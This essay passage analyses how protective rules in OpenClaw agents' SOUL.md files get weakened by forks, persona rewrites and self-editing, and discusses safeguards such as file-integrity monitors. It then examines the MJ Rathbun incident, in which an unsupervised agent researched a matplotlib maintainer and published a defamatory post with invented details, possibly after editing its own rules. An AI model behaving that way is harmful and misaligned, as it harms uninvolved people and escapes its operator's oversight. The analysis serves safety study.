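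Forks preserve permissive defaults just as well. According to both READMEs, the main session runs its tools directly on the user's computer unless the operator sets up a sandbox. Someone who copies the project for its careful treatment of strangers also copies this default, which gives the agent broad access to its owner's machine.

Ports are different because their developers start with new code. RustyClaw's author could copy SOUL.md by pasting about 50 lines, but would have to program the pairing rule from scratch. A port may have OpenClaw's cautious text without the software that backs it up, and a user who recognized the text could easily assume that the software was there too.

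Pairing controls only who can give the agent instructions by direct message. It has no effect on what the agent sends out, so it doesn't help an operator whose SOUL.md has lost its rule about unrequested posts.

### Detecting and reversing changes

Operators can already protect their own files. ClawDocs' unofficial *SOUL.md Guide* recommends keeping SOUL.md in Git, which records versions of files, so that people can see how a personality has changed and restore an earlier one. It also suggests that people with several agents give each its own SOUL.md and put common rules in a shared AGENTS.md. Changing an agent's persona would then leave the shared limits unchanged.

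skills.sh's *soul-guardian* describes an add-on that goes further. It stores approved copies of SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and other core files, compares the current files with them, restores unauthorized changes and alerts the user. Its baseline is whatever text exists on the day of installation, so it would faithfully preserve a file that had already lost its limits. The setup guide also recommends having the agent run the check from HEARTBEAT.md. The agent can edit that file or fail to follow it, so a timer outside the agent's control would be safer.

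Another project, SoulClaw, includes a security scan in the agent software itself. Its developers say in ClawSouls' *Claude Dispatch Validated the Market. Now Let's Talk About Safety* that it addresses both tampering with the soul file and gradual drift from the agent's stated character. A scan for malicious additions wouldn't necessarily catch a missing sentence. To catch the losses described here, the software would need a list of protections that should be present, however they are worded.

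### Locked sections and update notices

Maintainers could put the protective lines in a locked section that the software adds to every prompt, leaving only the personality in SOUL.md. Neither the Molty prompt nor a persona from a catalogue could then remove them. Users could still change the agent's tone freely.

A locked section would also give the maintainers much more influence over agents already in use. If OpenClaw had stored the rule about doubt this way, the change to "nobody asked for" would have reached every agent with the next update. Operators who liked the old rule would have lost it without touching their files. Moltbook's publisher had similar power through the instructions that agents fetched. The risk is smaller if updates can make the locked text stricter automatically but need the operator's consent to make it weaker. However, the change to the rule about asking made it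 stricter in some ways and weaker in others.

When the maintainers revise a protective line, an update notice could show operators the old and new sentences together and let them choose which to use. Operators would have to see the notice, though. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 106 releases in the 230 days before a long pause in the summer of 2026, or about one every two days. Few people could read that many release notes, so a notice about SOUL.md would have to be rare and separate from them.

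The software would also need a way to identify which files their owners had edited. RustyClaw checks whether a SOUL.md is still the default by comparing it with the text in the current program. If a new version changed that text, RustyClaw would treat an untouched file from an older version as customized. Keeping a record of every past template would solve this, and would let the software offer owners a simple replacement for untouched files.

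The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, publishes protective text for AGENTS.md that projects can copy and edit, including a ban on publishing without a named person's approval. It advises projects to delete any rule they won't enforce, "because a rule nobody follows is worse than no rule at all." A project that adopts the text this way knows that the rules exist. But the advice is better suited to a software team that can review each contribution than to a single operator, who might delete the rule about unrequested posts simply because no software enforces it. The approach also relies on an instruction not to post being enough to stop an agent, and the experiments on obedience don't support that.

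### Limits outside the text

Moving a limit into software protects it from rewriting, but this works only if software can check the limit. A program can detect that an email is about to go to a new address and hold it for approval. It can't easily determine whether the user asked for that email or whether the agent has doubts about it. Both versions of OpenClaw's rule depend on such a judgment. A rule enforced by software would have to be cruder. It might require approval for every first message to a new recipient, and users would probably come to approve many of these without reading them.

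Any such limit has to allow for the operator's freedom to change it. OpenClaw's MIT License lets anyone modify the code, so a lock can slow a determined operator but can't stop one. Many operators have good reasons to loosen a rule. For example, someone who runs an automated news account wants it to post without asking. A framework that made this impossible would push them toward a fork, where they might lose other protections. The argument for making rules somewhat harder to change is that the people who receive an agent's messages had no say in its settings.

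Pairing is a reasonable compromise, because the operator can turn it off but has to do so deliberately, and the diagnostic command reports the result. OpenClaw could treat protective text the same way. After a persona installation or a rewrite, `openclaw doctor` could report when SOUL.md and AGENTS.md no longer contain a rule about unrequested public actions, and offer to put one back. A language model would have to judge whether differently worded text means the same thing, and it would sometimes be wrong. But the operator could dismiss a mistaken warning in a few seconds, and someone who wants an agent without the rule could turn the warning off permanently.

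## The MJ Rathbun incident

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent with a heavily edited SOUL.md published an attack on a stranger, Scott Shambaugh. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. The agent's operator later released the SOUL.md file, but most of what is known about the incident comes from Shambaugh.

### A closed pull request

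The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that it had opened a pull request for a minor speed improvement that Matplotlib had labeled "Good first issue." Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to stand behind any new code, and it reserves such issues for beginners who want to learn. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

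The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story," and linked to it in the pull request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him online and presented invented details as fact. In the post, the agent blamed his decision on insecurity and prejudice. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Don't accept discrimination quietly." The agent then apologized and kept submitting code to other projects.

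The attack persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The experiment tested whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software without much help.

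According to the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator told the agent to schedule its own work, write a blog and post there often. The blog let the operator follow the agent's work without receiving messages from it. When the agent did report a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (The statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond," presumably a slip for "did not.") The operator's only response to the criticism that followed was "you should act more professional." The agent ran for another six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why.

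The agent worked inside a sandbox with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. It could still use those accounts to publish anything about other people.

### What the file kept, changed and lost

The released SOUL.md is clearly based on OpenClaw's early 2026 template. Much of the rest matches the Molty prompt, the rewriting prompt in OpenClaw's manual.

| | Text | Closest earlier text |
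|---|---|---|
| Kept | The files are the agent's memory; tell the user about edits; "This file is yours to evolve" | Template, word for word |
| Changed | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Template: "You're becoming someone" |
| Changed | Have strong opinions; skip stock openings | Template, made blunter by the Molty prompt |
| Changed | Be resourceful, and ask only when stuck | Template, with swearing added |
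| Changed | "Don't leak private shit" | Template: "Private things stay private. Period." |
| Changed | Be a coding agent "you'd actually want to use" | Template: an assistant "you'd actually want to talk to" |
| Added | Be brief, call things out, swear, be funny | Molty prompt, almost word for word |
| Added | "Don't stand down"; "Champion Free Speech" | None |
| Added | "Don't be an asshole"; "Everything else is fair game" | None |
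| Removed | When in doubt, ask before acting externally; be careful with anything public; behave like a guest; no half-baked replies; take care in group chats | Template |

The template still included the wording about an assistant "you'd actually want to talk to" on 12 February, when Skills421 (2026) copied it in *An interview with the creator of OpenClaw*.

Six of the file's nine Core Truths match the Molty prompt too closely for coincidence. The pronouns suggest that the prompt came first, though this is not certain. In the prompt, the user asks for brevity with "one sentence is what I get," and the file has "one sentence is what you get!" The user also writes "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so," and the file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." In both of the file's lines "you" means the user, although most of the file uses it for the agent. A model putting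 a user's request into its own words could easily produce that mixture.

If someone did use the prompt, its instruction to delete every rule that sounds corporate may explain the last row of the table. But the prompt also requires a set line about being good company at 2 a.m., which the released file doesn't have. The agent may have skipped that instruction, or someone may have rewritten the Vibe section later.

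The file contains none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, which is why Shambaugh finds it remarkable for how ordinary it is. But it has also lost all of the template's rules about acting in public, and "Everything else is fair game" lets the agent do anything the remaining rules don't forbid.

### Did the agent break its remaining rules?

By any ordinary reading, the attack broke both surviving rules about how to treat people, "Don't be an asshole" and "Charm over cruelty," which is part of the entry on calling things out. But both rules depend on judgment, and the same file told the agent not to let humans "bully or intimidate" it. A model that classified the closing of the pull request as discrimination could treat a harsh post as fair pushback.

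The agent probably followed the privacy rule, at least literally. It collected personal details about Shambaugh, but apparently from public pages, and nothing suggests that it revealed the operator's secrets. The template's version would have been no better here, since neither wording covers gathering public information to use against someone.

The operator could not say when two of the lines in SOUL.md had appeared, so it is unknown whether the agent followed the rule about reporting edits to the file. Either the agent changed the lines without reporting it, or it reported the change and the operator forgot or never read the message, or the operator wrote the lines.

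The deleted rule about asking when in doubt might not have stopped the attack either. The operator had asked for frequent blog posts and repeatedly told the agent to respond without checking. An agent with the full template could have concluded that it had permission to publish. The current wording, which requires a check before public actions "nobody asked for," would have been just as easy to satisfy. OpenClaw's stock AGENTS.md has a similar rule, so the agent may have had one in its context during the attack.

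### Who wrote the changes

Shambaugh considers two explanations for the file. The operator may have written it more or less as published, or the agent may have edited it repeatedly and drifted, depending on the starting text and what the agent read. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between, with the operator writing a few lines and the agent making some edits.

His evidence that the operator did the writing is that some lines contain human-looking errors, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment." Language models seldom misspell common words unless they are copying someone. His evidence that the agent did it includes the many lines that read like AI writing. The Molty prompt weakens that second point, because many OpenClaw users could paste it, and the polished lines about swearing and sterile corporate praise came from it almost unchanged. The operator could have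 pasted the prompt and left the agent to do the rewriting. In that case, OpenClaw's maintainers would have written the words, the operator would have decided to use them, and the model would have made the deletions.

The remaining lines have no known source. They include the two that the operator could not date, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech." The operator said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, where it could have picked up ideas. But the free speech line contains the misspelling "ammendment," which suggests a person wrote it.

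The apostrophes in SOUL.md are weak evidence that the operator added "Don't stand down." Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes, while the agent's blog posts have straight ones. In the copy of SOUL.md on his blog, "Don't stand down" is the only entry with curly apostrophes. This suggests that the entry came from a different source than the text around it, perhaps a word processor or a phone, but an agent could also have copied the line from a web page.

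The agent's SOUL.md is a plain-text file, so it doesn't record who typed each line. The operator can edit it, and the template includes an invitation for the agent to edit it too. Shambaugh asked to see the file's history before the operator came forward. Dated versions, matched with the chat logs, would probably show who wrote each line, but the operator released only one version.

In a final post about its configuration, the agent wrote of SOUL.md, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The model had no way to know which was true unless the framework had saved a record of the edits. The copy of SOUL.md in that post also lacks the last several lines of the operator's copy, including the invitation to self-edit, so it doesn't confirm that the invitation was still in the file.

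### How far self-editing can change an agent

Experiments show that agents do rewrite their own descriptions when they can. *MicroVerse* (2026) placed 25 simulated agents on a grid where survival depends on access to water. Each agent had a fixed starting profile and a second profile it could revise when reflecting on its experience. In the pilot data, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception, so an agent that edits itself may add restraints as well as drop them. The paper cautions that a revised profile doesn't prove that an agent's behavior changed.

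Reversing an edit to an agent's self-description may not undo the edit's effects. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment on an agent running GPT-4.1 mini, whose self-description called for careful, bounded reasoning that admits uncertainty. The experimenter replaced this with a description that favored short, decisive answers with few caveats, a shift similar to the one in Rathbun's file. The agent then built up memories over repeated tasks. When the experimenter restored the original description but kept the memories, the agent still showed the decisive style, and its answers fit the restored description poorly. Another model scored the answers, and the experiment tested only GPT-4.1 mini.

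If this holds for OpenClaw, restoring the stock SOUL.md after the attack might not have been enough. The agent had just written up its lessons about fighting back, and any copy in its memory could have kept influencing it. Moltbook could also have affected the agent through saved notes, without changing SOUL.md.

### Did a person order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without anyone instructing it or approving the text. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot by hand. These figures are his informed judgments rather than calculations.

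The activity record fits an agent working alone. Shambaugh found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack came eight hours in. The agent also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them. This is good evidence against the 5% scenario. It is much weaker evidence against the 20% scenario, because an operator could have typed "write a post about this guy" in a few seconds and the agent would have left almost the same traces.

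The apology and the lack of further attacks are better evidence that nobody ordered the post, since a troll would probably have continued. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days, and released no supporting logs. Someone also created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News, so it was possible to profit from the attention. Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably created the token.

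Li's study of Moltbook used breaks in an agent's regular schedule to detect human prompting. Shambaugh has published Rathbun's GitHub activity, so someone could look for such a break just before the attack. The result might be unclear, because much of the agent's activity was a response to other people, which also disrupts a schedule.

### Why an agent would write it

Even if the agent acted alone, the 75% figure doesn't explain why it attacked. The most obvious possible explanation is the added text. "Don't stand down" describes almost literally what the agent did, and "Call things out" and "Champion Free Speech" encourage similar behavior.

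The template text that the operator kept may have contributed. Before the file was public, Shambaugh imagined an operator who kept the template's Core Truths and added only a harmless job description, that of a scientific coding specialist that improves open-source code and writes about it. An agent told to be helpful, resourceful and opinionated might then treat a rejection as an attack on its purpose, and an indignant post would fit the instructions to be resourceful and opinionated. A great many OpenClaw agents had the template's lines in early 2026, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case like his, so those lines are probably not enough by themselves to cause this behavior. This is weaker evidence against his scenario, because few of those agents would have had the job of sending code to strangers and blogging about the results.

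The model must also have mattered, but nobody outside can say which model it was. The operator switched between several models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. As a result, nobody can blame the attack on one model's training. One model could also have written a line in SOUL.md that a different model later followed. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked on their websites. If so, the result may have depended on which model was running that night, or on the agent reaching the idea by small steps instead of receiving a direct request.

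Lack of supervision is the best-supported explanation, since the operator admits to it. It explains why nobody stopped the post and why the post stayed online after the apology, but not why the agent wrote an attack rather than a polite question or nothing at all.

### What one case can establish

If the operator's account is broadly true, the incident shows that an agent can harm a stranger without a jailbreak, an order or an openly malicious value file, even when its context includes a rule against being an asshole. Even if the operator did order the attack, the model carried it out despite that rule.

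The incident can't show how often this happens. People heard about Rathbun because it attacked someone, and nobody has counted the agents that had a pull request closed that month and moved on to the next project. It also can't show which line of the released file was responsible, because that file differs from the template in more than a dozen ways.

Researchers could narrow down the causes by replaying the dispute in a closed environment. Each agent would get the same rejected pull request, a working blog and one of three files: the released SOUL.md, the same file without "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech," or the early 2026 template. Half the agents in each group would also get the operator's instruction to respond without asking. Running each combination many times on several models would show how much the added lines, the template, the model and the lack of supervision each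 contributed. The experiment could not recreate what the agent had saved in its memory by that Tuesday evening, including anything from Moltbook.
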